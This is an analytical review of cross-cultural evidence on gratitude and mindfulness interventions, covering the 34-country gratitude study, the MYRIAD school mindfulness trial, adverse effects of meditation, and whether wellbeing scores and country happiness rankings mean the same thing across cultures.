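| Outcome | Average | Interval if τ = 0.10 | Countries below zero | Interval if τ = 0.19 | Countries below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
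| Higher positive affect | 0.37 | 0.17 to 0.57 | under 1% | 0.00 to 0.74 | 3% |
| Higher optimism | 0.24 | 0.04 to 0.44 | 1% | −0.13 to 0.61 | 10% |
| Lower negative affect | 0.22 | 0.02 to 0.42 | 1% | −0.15 to 0.59 | 12% |
| Lower envy | 0.16 | −0.04 to 0.36 | 5% | −0.21 to 0.53 | 20% |
| Higher indebtedness | 0.15 | −0.05 to 0.35 | 7% | −0.22 to 0.52 | 21% |
| Higher life satisfaction | 0.12 | −0.08 to 0.32 | 12% | −0.25 to 0.49 | 26% |

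We can narrow down τ a little, because Coles and colleagues expect only positive affect to improve in a randomly chosen country. If they used the usual 95% interval, the intervals for optimism and negative affect must include zero, which requires τ to be at least about 0.12 for optimism and 0.11 for negative affect. The τ = 0.10 columns are therefore too favorable for both outcomes.

An effect below zero means that people in that country would, on average, be slightly worse off than if they had done a control task, not that most of them would be harmed. Even with the larger τ, the exercise would lower life satisfaction by more than 0.2 in only about 5% of countries. The greater risk is that people in many countries would spend time on an exercise that barely changes how they judge their lives.

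The intervals also assume that the new country resembles the 34 in the study. The team chose those countries for their variety rather than at random, so the true spread across the world could be somewhat smaller or larger. All of this also assumes that a given score means the same thing in each country.

### Why East against West doesn't explain it

Before the 34-country study, most cross-cultural evidence came from comparing two or three groups. It suggested that gratitude exercises work better in Western, individualist societies than in collectivist ones, where people see themselves mainly as members of a group. In the best-known comparison, by Layous and colleagues in 2013, Americans gained more from gratitude than South Koreans did, but both groups gained about the same from acts of kindness. The kindness result makes it less likely that South Koreans simply avoid reporting improvements.

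The psychologist Lilian Shin and colleagues have suggested that help is an expected part of daily life in collectivist cultures and not "an uplifting surprise". Someone who thinks a cousin had a duty to help may feel no happier after writing about it. Gratitude may also bring more mixed feelings. *Gratitude and health behaviours* cites a 2017 comparison of Americans and Indians by Titova and colleagues as evidence that gratitude produces different positive and negative feelings in Western and non-Western cultures. An essay on the John Templeton Foundation's website links gratitude in Hinduism closely to indebtedness, because Hinduism emphasises duty and obligation in relationships.

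Evidence from Japan seemed to fit the same pattern. *Distinct associations between gratitude, self-esteem, and optimism with subjective and psychological well-being* describes a four-week trial at a local government institution. Once a week, some employees listed up to five coworkers they felt grateful to, and others listed up to five events. Positive affect rose in both groups, which did not differ significantly on any outcome.

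But that trial's result may have more to do with the control task than with Japan. *Effects of gratitude intervention on mental health and well-being among workers* includes it alongside two other four-week trials of gratitude lists at work. One, whose control group recorded hassles, found benefits for stress, depression, mood and life satisfaction. The other, whose control group did no task, found no significant benefit for mood, life satisfaction or job satisfaction, much like the Japanese trial.

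The 34-country study used the same controls everywhere and still found little effect in Japan, so the weak response there is probably real. Norway's result is harder to explain, because a rich, individualist, Western country should, by the usual account, respond much as the United States does. Mexico, where the exercises worked best, is usually classed as more collectivist than Norway. A designer who adjusted a gratitude feature for "Eastern" users but not for "Western" ones would misjudge how Norwegians respond.

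Coles and colleagues looked at 12 cultural differences that might better explain why the effects vary between countries. Jones singles out three: how strictly people enforce social norms, how far they accept unequal power, and how religious they are. Religion is a plausible candidate, since many religions teach people to give thanks and one of the six exercises was a letter to God. But Coles and colleagues rightly call this analysis exploratory, because with 12 possible explanations and only 34 countries, one could easily fit by chance. If none of the 12 mattered and they were unrelated to each other, there would be a 46% chance that at least one would pass an ordinary 5% significance test. Choi and colleagues found no convincing explanation in a larger body of trials.

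Countries may also be the wrong unit of comparison. YES! Magazine's *How Cultural Differences Shape Your Gratitude* (2019) describes a theory in which gratitude does best where people value close relationships but enter into them freely. On that theory, people in large Chinese or Indian cities might respond differently from people in the countryside. Vannoy and colleagues cite a study that found differences within the United States, where Latino and European Americans rated gratitude as more desirable and appropriate than East Asian Americans did.

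Gratitude exercises might have a weak effect in Norway because they make people grateful but no happier, or because they don't make people grateful in the first place. Boggio seems to suspect the second, since he asked Jones, "How can we induce gratitude in Norway? And in Japan?" If he is right, exercises designed for each country might work where the standard ones don't. Otherwise, even exercises that made Norwegians more grateful would leave them no happier. An early plan for McCullough's cross-cultural project, the Psychological Science Accelerator's *AF002*, included locally adapted exercises alongside the standard ones, which researchers had mostly developed with participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies.

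### When a gratitude letter backfires

People within a country also differ in how they respond. Vannoy and colleagues sorted 487 letter writers by how their feelings changed into three groups, which they named Buffered, Mixed Feelings and Backfired. The letter writers came from three experiments, two with students in California and one with Australian adults.

After writing, the Buffered group had fewer negative feelings and about the same level of positive ones. They had started out more upset, scoring 3.85 out of 7 for negative feelings, against about 2.3 in the other two groups. The Mixed Feelings group felt happier and more moved, but also more indebted. Independent raters judged their letters the most detailed and genuine. In the Backfired group, positive feelings fell and negative ones rose. This group had started with the highest level of positive feelings, and their letters tended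 to be more superficial than those of the Mixed Feelings group.

The size of the Backfired group doesn't measure how many people gratitude harms. The analysis sorted people by how much they changed relative to the average writer, so some people in this group may have gained less than others did. The three groups also weren't sharply separated, scoring 0.22 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1. Because the analysis had no control group, the usual drift of moods back towards normal could explain much of the difference between the Buffered and Backfired groups.

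The groups didn't differ significantly in age, gender or ethnicity, so these were little help in predicting who would react badly. Asian participants made up 27% of the Backfired group and 18% of the Buffered group. The researchers expected a difference in that direction, but it could be due to chance. A person's mood at the start was a better predictor. If that result holds up in controlled trials, it would make more sense to suggest a gratitude letter to someone having a bad day than to someone who is already happy.

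### Is it good to feel indebted?

Coles and colleagues count the rise in indebtedness as one of the "theorized improvements" that gratitude produced, alongside better mood and less envy. An earlier version of their paper also called the changes improvements and described them as consistent with "multiple theoretical accounts". The theories give good reason to expect that gratitude will make people feel indebted, but they don't show that feeling indebted is good for people.

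Europa Press and Jones made the result sound even better in their news coverage by reporting an increase in feelings of "social reciprocity". In the American experiments, Dang and colleagues measured indebtedness by asking people how "indebted" and "obligated" they felt, and few people would describe feeling obligated as pleasant. The exercises that improved mood most, the letter and the text, also increased these feelings most.

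This is arguably a gain, because a sense of debt can lead people to return favours, which friendships depend on. Boggio told Jones that people who receive something important often feel happy and indebted at once, and he thinks gratitude helps people form bonds. Vannoy and colleagues found some support for this view. Before people wrote their letters, those who felt more indebted also tended to feel more anxious or unhappy. Afterwards, that link had almost disappeared, and indebtedness was more closely associated with feeling moved and uplifted. Indebtedness fell slightly in the Backfired group, so a growing sense of debt is unlikely to explain why the exercise went wrong for them.

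Other evidence suggests that feeling indebted has a downside. Even after the letters, people who felt more indebted tended to feel more guilty and ashamed. Vannoy and colleagues put "indebted" on the same scale as "guilty", "embarrassed" and "ashamed", while Coles and colleagues counted an increase in indebtedness as an improvement. Researchers have also suggested that guilt and indebtedness explain why South Koreans gained less from gratitude exercises. That explanation is hard to reconcile with counting indebtedness as a benefit everywhere.

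Gratitude probably feels different depending on where people live. In an article for the John Templeton Foundation, McCullough says that indebtedness is "one of the primary emotions" people feel in Japan, China or Korea when someone does them a kindness. According to the article, Americans tend to associate the word with guilt or a loss of independence. In Japan and Korea, people often express thanks by saying "I'm sorry". Yet a sense of obligation doesn't seem to spoil gratitude. In *Gratitude and Subjective Well-Being among Koreans*, Yoo (2020) surveyed 761 adults and found that gratitude was still important to their wellbeing, even though it implies indebtedness in Korea's Confucian culture. The survey can't show that gratitude made them happier, but it is evidence against the idea that gratitude and obligation are opposites.

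The effect of a gratitude exercise also depends on the person. A man who writes to thank his sister for years of looking after their parents may decide to call her more often. He may also be reminded that he owes her more than he can return.

Anyone who combines these outcomes into a single score, as the designer of an AI benchmark might, has to decide whether indebtedness should raise or lower it. The average improvement across Coles and colleagues' six outcomes is 0.21 if indebtedness counts as a benefit and 0.16 if it counts as a harm. More data would make both averages more precise, but choosing between them requires a view about whether people are better off feeling indebted to each other.

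## Mindfulness from small trials to whole populations

A mindfulness course takes far more effort than a gratitude list, and it somewhat reduces distress in adults who sign up. But in a trial with more than 8,000 pupils in British schools, a version of the course made no difference on average, and it may have left pupils who were already struggling slightly worse off.

### What the training teaches

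Most courses use a few basic exercises. *Self-administered mindfulness interventions reduce stress in a large, randomized controlled multi-site study* (Sparacio et al., 2024) tested four that mindfulness practitioners often recommend. In a body scan, people move their attention from one body part to the next, and in mindful breathing they follow the breath without trying to change it. Mindful walking means noticing how the feet touch the ground. In a loving-kindness meditation, people direct kind feelings towards themselves and then someone else. A full course adds everyday tasks, such as eating attentively, and discussions in which a teacher asks people what they noticed.

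Suppose a girl lies awake thinking she will fail tomorrow's exam. She may follow that thought to the next and be very upset an hour later. Mindfulness teachers hope that, with practice, she will recognise it as a passing thought, let it be, and return her attention to her breathing. The practice is supposed to protect her mental health by teaching her to control her attention and respond more calmly to her feelings.

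Mindfulness exercises come from Buddhist meditation. *A Systematic Review on the State of the Art of Culturally Adapted...* (Li, McIntyre and colleagues, 2024) reports that the people who turned them into courses removed the religious elements and relied on Western psychology instead. Most courses now aim to improve a person's own health, wellbeing and performance, with less emphasis on relationships and society. Some critics call the result "white mindfulness" and object to the belief that one standard curriculum benefits people of every background. Their wider argument is about racism and colonialism, but researchers can test the belief about a standard curriculum whether or not they accept that argument.

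### The MYRIAD trial

Schools seemed a good place to teach mindfulness because many mental health problems begin in adolescence and schools can reach nearly every child. Earlier reviews had found small benefits, mostly from small trials with short follow-ups. Kuyken, Ball and colleagues (2022) sought firmer evidence in the MYRIAD (My Resilience in Adolescence) trial, reported in *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of universal school-based mindfulness training*.

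The trial covered 84 UK secondary schools and 8,376 pupils, whose average age was 12. Of these schools, 43 were randomly assigned to teach a mindfulness course and 41 to continue their usual social and emotional lessons, which cover subjects such as relationships and health. In the mindfulness course, specially trained teachers from each school gave ten lessons of 30 to 50 minutes, combining short meditations with class discussion and some psychology. The trial had a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

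After a year, the two groups were almost identical on all three main outcomes.

| Outcome | Difference in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval | Mindfulness group was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of depression | 0.005 | −0.05 to 0.06 | very slightly worse |
| Social, emotional and behavioural difficulties | 0.02 | −0.02 to 0.07 | very slightly worse |
| Wellbeing | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.07 | very slightly better |

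Unlike the small trials behind early happiness research, MYRIAD was large enough to distinguish a small effect from none. Even the most positive figure in the table, a wellbeing gain of 0.07 standard deviations, would move an average pupil only from the 50th to the 53rd percentile.

Kuyken and colleagues also checked 28 secondary outcomes and found differences on five, all unfavorable to the mindfulness course. Pupils who took the course reported more hyperactivity and inattention at both follow-ups. Just after the course, they had slightly more symptoms of panic and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and lower mindfulness scores. A year later, their teachers reported more emotional problems. The differences were marginal, and with so many outcomes and two follow-ups, chance could account for about three such results. Even so, the results make it less likely that the trial missed a benefit.

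The economic analysis was much more favourable, estimating an 83% chance that the course was good value for money. Economists often measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year in full health, and the UK's health service will pay about £20,000 for one. The course cost only £71 per pupil and gained an estimated 0.012 of a year, worth about £240 at that price, but the confidence interval for the gain included zero. When the researchers measured benefit by depression, difficulties or wellbeing instead, the chance of good value fell below 40%, so a policymaker who saw only the 83% figure might have bought the course for every school in the country.

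### Pupils attended the lessons but did not learn the skills

Poor attendance can't explain the result. The average pupil went to nine of the ten lessons, and teachers covered 83% of the material. But pupils hardly practised at home, scoring about 1 on a scale from 0 (never) to 5 (almost every day). They rated the course's acceptability 4.7 out of 10 on average, but some loved it and others hated it.

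*School-based mindfulness training in early adolescence* (Montero-Marin, Allwood and colleagues, 2022) used the trial's data to examine the skills through which the lessons were meant to help, mindfulness and executive function (the ability to plan, concentrate and control impulses). Pupils whose skills improved during the term tended to have better mental health a year later, as the theory predicts. But the course barely improved either skill. Whether a pupil's school taught mindfulness explained at most 0.2% of the variation in how much pupils' skills changed.

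The link between skills and mental health is also weaker evidence than it looks, because pupils weren't assigned to improve their skills, and something else may have improved both. For example, a boy whose parents stop fighting may find it easier to concentrate and to be cheerful. The skill scores also came from questionnaires, and pupils who had just learned to notice their minds wandering might have rated themselves as less attentive. Still, because the course did so little to teach mindfulness, its failure is better evidence against the course than against mindfulness.

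Pupils may have learned so little for several reasons. Ten lessons take between five and eight hours in total, while the original adult programme has more than twenty hours of classes plus daily practice at home. Montero-Marin and colleagues point out that the exercises require people to reflect on their own thinking, which many 11-year-olds find hard. Kuyken and colleagues wonder whether schoolteachers are the right people to teach meditation, since it calls for a very different approach from ordinary lessons.

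### How an average of zero can hide harm

Montero-Marin and colleagues also used a statistical model to sort pupils into a low-risk and a high-risk group, based mainly on their mental health at the start. High-risk pupils who took the mindfulness course scored 1.47 points higher on the depression questionnaire a year later, and 0.88 points lower on wellbeing, than high-risk pupils who had the usual lessons. These differences are about 0.12 and 0.09 standard deviations, too small to matter clinically for a typical pupil.

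The overall result gave no sign of this. Suppose that a third of pupils were at high risk, which is roughly the share whose depression scores were above the low range. The average difference for all pupils was only 0.1 points, so the other two-thirds must have done about 0.6 points better with mindfulness:

(1/3 × 1.47) + (2/3 × −0.6) ≈ 0.1

On these figures, the course would have helped the pupils who needed it least and harmed those who needed it most, while appearing to have no effect overall.

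The course may not have had this effect. The researchers ran many tests without correcting for the number of tests, and they say they found no more significant results than chance would produce. They describe the analysis as exploratory, so another trial would be needed to confirm any idea it suggests. The effect is at least plausible, because a short course may make an unhappy child more aware of upsetting thoughts without giving enough help in dealing with them.

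A later trial in England offered a partial check. *Effectiveness of school mental health and wellbeing promotion* (Deighton, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) covers 20,489 pupils in 213 schools, some of which did five minutes of mindfulness exercises every day. Again, mindfulness had no significant average effect on emotional difficulties in either primary or secondary schools. But secondary pupils who started with emotional difficulties did better with mindfulness than their classmates, the opposite of the MYRIAD result. In primary schools, children with earlier symptoms or special educational needs seemed to do worse, though only at the later follow-up.

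Deighton and colleagues conclude that mindfulness "shows promise" in secondary schools that practise it regularly, because pupils who got more of it appeared to improve a great deal, but the size of that improvement is hard to believe. They estimate that about 30% of pupils would have received at least 207 minutes, and that these pupils' difficulties fell by 38 percentile points, or more than one standard deviation for an average pupil. The average effect across all pupils was only 0.07. For both figures to be right, the other 70% would have had to get worse by about 0.4 standard deviations from doing less mindfulness. Relaxation exercises showed the reverse pattern, with more practice apparently helping primary pupils and harming secondary ones. An unreliable estimation method is a more likely explanation than five minutes of quiet having such large and contradictory effects.

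Neither trial settles who, if anyone, is harmed by school mindfulness, but both give good reason to choose vulnerable groups before seeing the data and to report their results separately.

### Why the results for adults look better

In the most encouraging large experiment, Sparacio and colleagues asked 2,239 people at 37 sites to listen to a single 15-minute recording on their phones. Four groups each heard a different mindfulness exercise, and a fifth heard an extract from a story by John le Carré, Ernest Hemingway or J. R. R. Tolkien. Straight afterwards, everyone rated statements such as "I am tense". All four mindfulness groups reported less stress than the story group. The body scan had the largest effect (d = −0.56), and the others ranged from −0.45 to −0.48.

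The le Carré extract, from a spy novel, was more stressful than the Tolkien. Excluding the people who heard the le Carré, the body scan's advantage falls to about 0.49. The evidence for mindful walking no longer meets the researchers' standard, but the evidence for the other three exercises still does. People may also have guessed that a meditation recording was supposed to relax them.

In *Systematic review and individual participant data meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials*, Galante, Friedrich and colleagues (2023) analyzed the original records of 2,371 adults from 13 trials of whole mindfulness courses in eight countries. One to six months after a course, participants were 0.32 standard deviations less distressed than people who had not taken one. The effect did not clearly depend on age, gender, education or initial distress.

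The effect also seemed consistent across settings. The team's 2021 review, which relied on published summaries, had found wide variation between them. For nine trials included in both reviews, the summaries gave a prediction interval from a fall in distress of 0.62 to a rise of 0.07, while the original records showed no detectable variation. Some apparent differences between places can therefore come from reviewers having to reconstruct results from published papers, although 13 trials are too few to rule out real differences.

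These findings fit with MYRIAD once we compare what each study tested.

| | MYRIAD | Sparacio and colleagues | Galante and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Schoolchildren aged about 12 | Mostly students, average age 22 | Adults, median age 34 |
| Who chose the training | The school | People who volunteered for a study | People who volunteered for a course |
| Training | Ten lessons | One 15-minute recording | A group course with a teacher |
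| Comparison | Usual social and emotional lessons | A recorded story | No course |
| Outcome | Depression risk, difficulties, wellbeing | Stress at that moment | Distress |
| Time of measurement | One year | Immediately | One to six months after the course |
| Result | No detectable effect | 0.45 to 0.56 less stress | 0.32 less distress |

The result from Sparacio and colleagues hardly conflicts with MYRIAD, because a recording can calm someone for a few minutes without changing their life a year later. The adult courses are a closer comparison, and their results probably differ from MYRIAD's partly because the adults chose to take part. Adults who sign up for a course want it to work and are more likely to practise. Galante and colleagues limit their conclusions to such volunteers, and note that the little evidence on compulsory courses for adults shows no benefit. Chatbot users resemble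 these volunteers when they ask for help with stress, but are more like the MYRIAD pupils when they get an unrequested suggestion to meditate.

The comparison groups also matter. Adults did better with mindfulness than with nothing, but Galante and colleagues found no evidence that it beat alternatives such as exercise or a stress management course. Only four of their trials included such an alternative, so they may have missed a real advantage. In MYRIAD, every school in the comparison group was already teaching social and emotional skills. If much of the benefit for adults comes from meeting a supportive group every week, schoolchildren who see the same classmates and teachers every day would have less to gain. This can't be the whole explanation, because about half of the MYRIAD classes added mindfulness to their usual lessons and still saw no benefit.

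### Unpleasant experiences during meditation

Many people who meditate report anxiety, disturbing memories or a sense of distance from others. *Incidence and Predictors of Meditation-Related Unusual Experiences and Adverse Effects* (Van Dam, Targett and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 886 American adults who had meditated. According to Scimex's *Greater awareness on risks and benefits of meditation needed*, 58.4% reported an unpleasant or harmful effect at some point, and 9.1% said such effects had made it harder for them to function. An earlier international survey, *Prevalence, predictors and types of unpleasant and adverse effects of meditation*, found that 22% had had unpleasant experiences.

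The wording of the question accounts for much of this difference. People report fewer problems when they answer an open question than when they work through a list. Beloborodova, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence and Predictors of Self-Reported Adverse Experiences in Digital Meditation Training*, found this within a single group. Of 396 distressed American adults who had used a meditation app for four weeks, 10.1% said it had caused them distressing experiences. When the same people worked through a list of ten specific problems, 41.9% reported at least one. But more than half of those who did rated at least one of these experiences as neutral or positive. Greater sensitivity to sound, for instance, was often welcome.

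Impairment is a better measure of harm. It affected 3% of the adults and 6.7% of a separate group of 315 students, and usually lasted no more than a day. People who started out more depressed or lonely were more likely to report bad experiences. About 90% of those who had bad experiences were still glad they had learned to meditate or used the app.

It is much harder to tell whether meditation caused these problems, since distressed people have bad days anyway. Beloborodova and colleagues compared the adults who meditated with those who had done only the app's lessons or a five-minute introduction. The two groups reported problems at similar rates, which the researchers take as a sign that meditation did not cause them. But the comparison group had at most 47 people, and nobody had assigned them to skip the meditations. A 10% rate of problems would be about five people, so the comparison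 could easily have missed a real difference.

Three randomised trials that Beloborodova and colleagues cite are stronger evidence. In each, depression or anxiety was less likely to worsen among people who got digital meditation training than among people on a waiting list. This suggests that such training prevents more deterioration than it causes, at least among the kinds of people who join these trials, but it doesn't show that nobody is harmed. Researchers also tend to leave out those at greatest risk. Sparacio and colleagues excluded anyone with a history of mental illness, and Beloborodova and colleagues excluded students with severe depression and adults with a history of psychosis or mania.

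In *Does Meditation Come With Side Effects?*, an Association for Psychological Science article, Van Dam sensibly concludes from his survey that "these practices are not for everyone." He adds that someone who gets nothing from meditation isn't necessarily doing it wrong. Many people feel better for meditating, but an adviser who assumes mindfulness is good for everyone may tell a person in distress to keep going when they should stop.

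### What happens in other cultures

Sparacio and colleagues tested four exercises at sites in several countries, and three showed no measurable variation between sites. This is weak evidence about culture, because everyone in the study was fluent in English and lived in Europe, North America or Australia. The sites were also small. An average site had about 12 people for each of the five recordings, which gives each site's result a standard error of about 0.41, so only very large differences would have shown up.

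When researchers take mindfulness to a new population, they often adapt it first. A framework that Bernal and colleagues published in 1995 lists eight considerations: language, persons (such as the match between teacher and student), metaphors, content, concepts, goals, methods and context. Translating a course into Arabic and replacing its examples is fairly easy, but it takes more thought to ask whether people in the new population share its goals.

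Saudi students described the easier kind of problem in *Facilitators, Barriers, and Cultural Appropriateness of Mindfulness-Based Interventions*. Teachers often compare thoughts to passing trains, but one student said she had no train in her life to watch. In *Culturally Adapting an Internet-Delivered Mindfulness Intervention for Indonesian University Students*, the researchers simplified the language and avoided the word "meditation" because of its religious associations, but they left the theory behind the Australian original unchanged.

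Many adaptations of mindfulness courses leave the goals and concepts unchanged. *Cultural Adaptations of Mindfulness-Based Interventions for Psychosocial Well-Being...* (2025) covers ten studies of courses for ethnic minorities. Of these, 60% adapted the language and 60% the content, while goals and concepts were changed least often. *Cultural adaptations of third-wave psychotherapies in Gulf Cooperation Council countries*, a review of mindfulness and related therapies, calls adaptation overall "relatively inadequate". Only two studies stated the language of the course, so the reviewers had to assume that most courses were in Arabic.

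Courses for First Nations peoples are an exception. Li and colleagues found nine studies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, and all nine had adapted both the course's goals and its concepts. Participants mostly improved, and some said the course helped them reconnect with their culture. But the studies had only 125 participants in total, too few to show whether the courses worked or whether the adaptations helped.

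Chinese sport is the clearest example of why goals matter. A Western mindfulness programme for athletes asks them to work out what they personally value and act on it. *Exploring mindfulness interventions across cultures* (2024) reports that Chinese martial arts athletes found this difficult because they had learned to think about values in terms of society and their duties to it. Chinese psychologists therefore wrote a version that starts from those shared values. Mindfulness has Buddhist roots, but it had become more individualist in the West and had to be changed again to suit athletes in China.

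Across 18 trials, the Chinese version seemed to work much better than the Western original. Its effect on mindfulness was g = 1.27, compared with 0.52 for the original, and its effect on sporting performance was 0.95, against 0.55. However, the reviewers averaged the trials of each programme separately, so the comparison was not randomised. The Chinese trials may have had different athletes, control groups or standards, and an effect as large as 1.27 is itself suspicious. A fair test would randomly assign Chinese athletes to one version or the other.

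There are too few cross-cultural trials of mindfulness courses in general to judge how well they work across countries. The 13 trials that Galante and colleagues pooled included some from Chile, Taiwan and Thailand, but poorer countries were under-represented. Mindfulness research has no study comparable to the 34-country gratitude study, and without one nobody can usefully estimate how much the effects vary between countries, or how likely a course is to help in a country where researchers haven't tried it.

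Such a study would also need a measure of mindfulness that works the same way everywhere. The most widely used questionnaire has 39 items and, as *Racial and Gender Differences in Mindfulness, Engaged Living, and Psychological Inflexibility* explains, covers five things: noticing experiences, putting feelings into words, acting with awareness, not judging inner experiences and not reacting to them. Someone whose family rarely talked about feelings might score low on putting them into words without being any less attentive. The reviews of adapted courses hint at this kind of problem. Participants from ethnic minorities became less depressed, stressed and anxious, but their mindfulness scores did not consistently rise. Either the questionnaires missed a real change, or something other than mindfulness was helping.

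Researchers have begun to compare how these questionnaires perform in different languages. In *Psychometric Evaluation of the 15-Item Five Facet Mindfulness Questionnaire*, Wong, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested a shorter version on English- and Chinese-speaking adults who use mental health services. But two groups of patients can't show how the questionnaire performs in the general populations of dozens of countries. We can compare a course's effects in Jakarta and London only if the same score means the same thing in both cities.

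## Whether people everywhere mean and want the same happiness

A higher wellbeing score is equally good news in two countries only if the score means the same thing in both and people in both want to score higher. Researchers have examined both conditions, and neither fully holds.

In the Global Flourishing Study, a survey of more than 200,000 people, Indonesia ranked first of 22 countries and territories and Japan ranked last (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025, *The Global Flourishing Study*). But in the World Happiness Report, the best-known ranking of countries by happiness, Indonesia is 87th of 147 and Japan is 61st (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026, *International evidence on happiness and social media*).

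### How a life becomes a score

Psychologists describe a person's answer to a question with a simple model:

item score = intercept + loading × true level + error

The true level is how satisfied the person really is. The loading is how many points the answer rises when the true level rises by one. The intercept raises or lowers everyone's answers by the same amount. Error covers everything else, such as a bad night's sleep, and averages out across many people.

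Suppose people in three countries are equally satisfied with their lives, at 7 out of 10. In Country B, praising your own life seems boastful, so everyone answers one point lower than an equally satisfied person in Country A would. In Country C, people avoid both ends of the scale, so big differences in satisfaction produce only small differences in their answers. Researchers then run the same trial in each country, testing an exercise that raises true satisfaction from 7 to 7.5.

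| | Intercept | Loading | Control group's score | Treated group's score | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1 | 0.9 | 7.3 | 7.75 | 0.45 |
| Country B | 0 | 0.9 | 6.3 | 6.75 | 0.45 |
| Country C | 3.15 | 0.45 | 6.3 | 6.525 | 0.225 |

The control groups in Countries A and B differ by one point although their lives are equally good. A bigger survey wouldn't remove the gap, because it isn't due to chance. One point is also a lot in an international ranking. Finland leads the 2026 World Happiness Report with 7.76, and if Finns had rated the same lives one point lower, Finland would have ranked about 24th.

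A trial inside one country avoids this problem. Both groups share the same intercept, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one average from the other:

(intercept + loading × 7.5) − (intercept + loading × 7) = loading × 0.5

The difference in loading still affects the comparison. The exercise did as much good in Country C as in Country B, but the measured gain is half as large. Dividing by the standard deviation to get an effect size corrects part of this, because a low loading also reduces the spread of scores. If true satisfaction has a standard deviation of 1.5 and error has one of 1, the standard deviation of the scores is √(loading² × 1.5² + 1²), and the effect size is about 0.27 in Country B and 0.19 in Country C.

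Unequal loadings could therefore explain some of the variation between countries in the gratitude trials, but they probably don't explain why gratitude exercises hardly improved mood in Norway. For them to explain that, the loading there would have to be close to zero, which would mean that Norwegians' answers had almost nothing to do with how they felt.

A trial also removes the effect of the intercept only if the exercise doesn't change the intercept. Someone who has just listed five blessings may feel it would be ungrateful to complain about life, and may give a higher answer without being any more satisfied.

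### Testing whether a questionnaire works the same way everywhere

Nobody can observe true levels directly, so researchers compare responses across the items in a questionnaire. If people in two countries answer most items alike, but those in one country score much lower on "proud", the intercept for "proud" probably differs, perhaps because the translated word sounds more conceited.

Measurement invariance means that a questionnaire relates to what it measures in the same way in every group. Researchers test for it in three steps, each stricter than the one before:

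1. The same items go together in every country. If they don't, the questionnaire isn't measuring one thing in all of them.
2. The loadings are equal. Researchers can then compare differences within countries, such as the effect of an exercise.
3. The intercepts are equal as well. Only then can researchers compare the countries' averages.

In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran these tests on 16 short scales of feelings, using answers from European Americans, East Asian Americans and people in East Asia. Fifteen scales passed the test of loadings and the other narrowly missed, but only five passed the test of intercepts. For most of these feelings, researchers can therefore compare effects between the groups with some confidence, but not raw averages.

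Even a scale that passes all three steps may mislead, because the tests detect only differences between items. If people in one country mark themselves down equally on every item out of modesty, their answers look exactly like those of less happy people.

Many large surveys rely on single questions, and researchers can't run the tests on just one question. The Global Flourishing Study measures gratitude by asking people how far they agree that a list of everything they felt grateful for would be very long. Okuzono, Cowden and colleagues (2025) report in *Sociodemographic Variation in Gratitude Using a Cross-National Analysis with 22 Countries* that interviews during the survey's development suggested people in different countries understood some questions differently. They therefore analysed each country separately before combining the results, which doesn't require the question to work the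 same way everywhere. But the paper also ranks the countries by average gratitude, and that comparison depends on equal intercepts.

The flourishing questions also seem to work differently from place to place. Padgett, Felton and colleagues (2026), in *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder*, calculated how closely people's life satisfaction matched their answers to 11 other questions, on subjects such as health, purpose and friendships. The average correlation was 0.72 in Hong Kong and only 0.24 in Kenya. Perhaps a satisfying life in Kenya depends less on these things, or perhaps many people in Hong Kong give much the same number to every question. Either way, an average of the 12 answers doesn't mean quite the same thing in both places.

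### The happiest country depends on the question

The World Happiness Report ranks countries by answers to one question, which asks people where they stand on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. The Global Flourishing Study averages answers to ten questions about happiness, health, meaning, character and relationships. A second version of its measure adds two questions about money worries and basic security. The table shows where ten of the study's 22 countries rank among all 22 on each measure.

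| Country | Ladder | Flourishing without finances | Flourishing with finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1 | 18 | 13 |
| Israel | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Mexico | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| United States | 6 | 15 | 12 |
| United Kingdom | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Philippines | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Japan | 13 | 22 | 22 |
| Indonesia | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| Nigeria | 18 | 5 | 6 |
| Egypt | 22 | 10 | 7 |

Israel and Mexico rank high on every measure, but most of the others rank very differently from one measure to another. Across all 22 countries, the correlation between the ladder ranking and either flourishing ranking is about zero.

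Padgett and colleagues think the ladder is a worse measure than a plain question about life satisfaction. They cite qualitative research suggesting that the ladder question makes people think mainly of money and status. In all 22 countries, ladder answers matched the rest of the flourishing index less closely than answers to the plain question did. Padgett and colleagues say that switching to the plain question would probably change the World Happiness Report's ranking considerably and draw attention away from Scandinavia towards countries such as Indonesia. They expected ladder answers to track money worries more closely, but in 14 of the 22 countries answers to the plain question did, which doesn't fit their account.

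Helliwell and colleagues defend the ladder because it lets people judge their lives by their own standards, whereas an index depends on which questions researchers include. They add that six living conditions, including income, health and having someone to count on, explain about 76% of the variation in ladder scores across countries and years, but only 43% of the variation in positive emotions and 35% in negative ones. This is weaker support for the ladder if people think about money when they answer, because income would also explain much of the variation in answers to a question about money. The countries where people most often report positive emotions are a very different group from those at the top of the ladder. Six of the top ten for positive emotions are in Latin America, two are in Southeast Asia, and only one is in Western Europe.

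Differences between the two surveys' samples and methods can't be the main reason for the disagreement. *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing* ranks 162 countries in two ways using answers from the same survey. Indonesia is 89th on the ladder and 10th on an index of flourishing. Uzbekistan moves from 59th to 5th, and Denmark from 1st to 13th. Indexes of flourishing also disagree with each other. Australia is 3rd of 162 countries on this index, but 19th of 22 in the Global Flourishing Study when finances are left out.

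In *More proof that money isn't everything* (Harvard Gazette, 2025), Tyler VanderWeele, who led the Global Flourishing Study, said the ranking was the study's biggest surprise. He took it as strong evidence that money alone doesn't make people flourish. He may well be right, but the ranking is weak evidence because it assumes equal intercepts, meaning that equally flourishing people in different countries would, on average, give the same answer to each question. One of the ten questions asks people whether they always act to promote good, even in difficult situations. A modest person might hesitate to answer 10, however good their life or character was.

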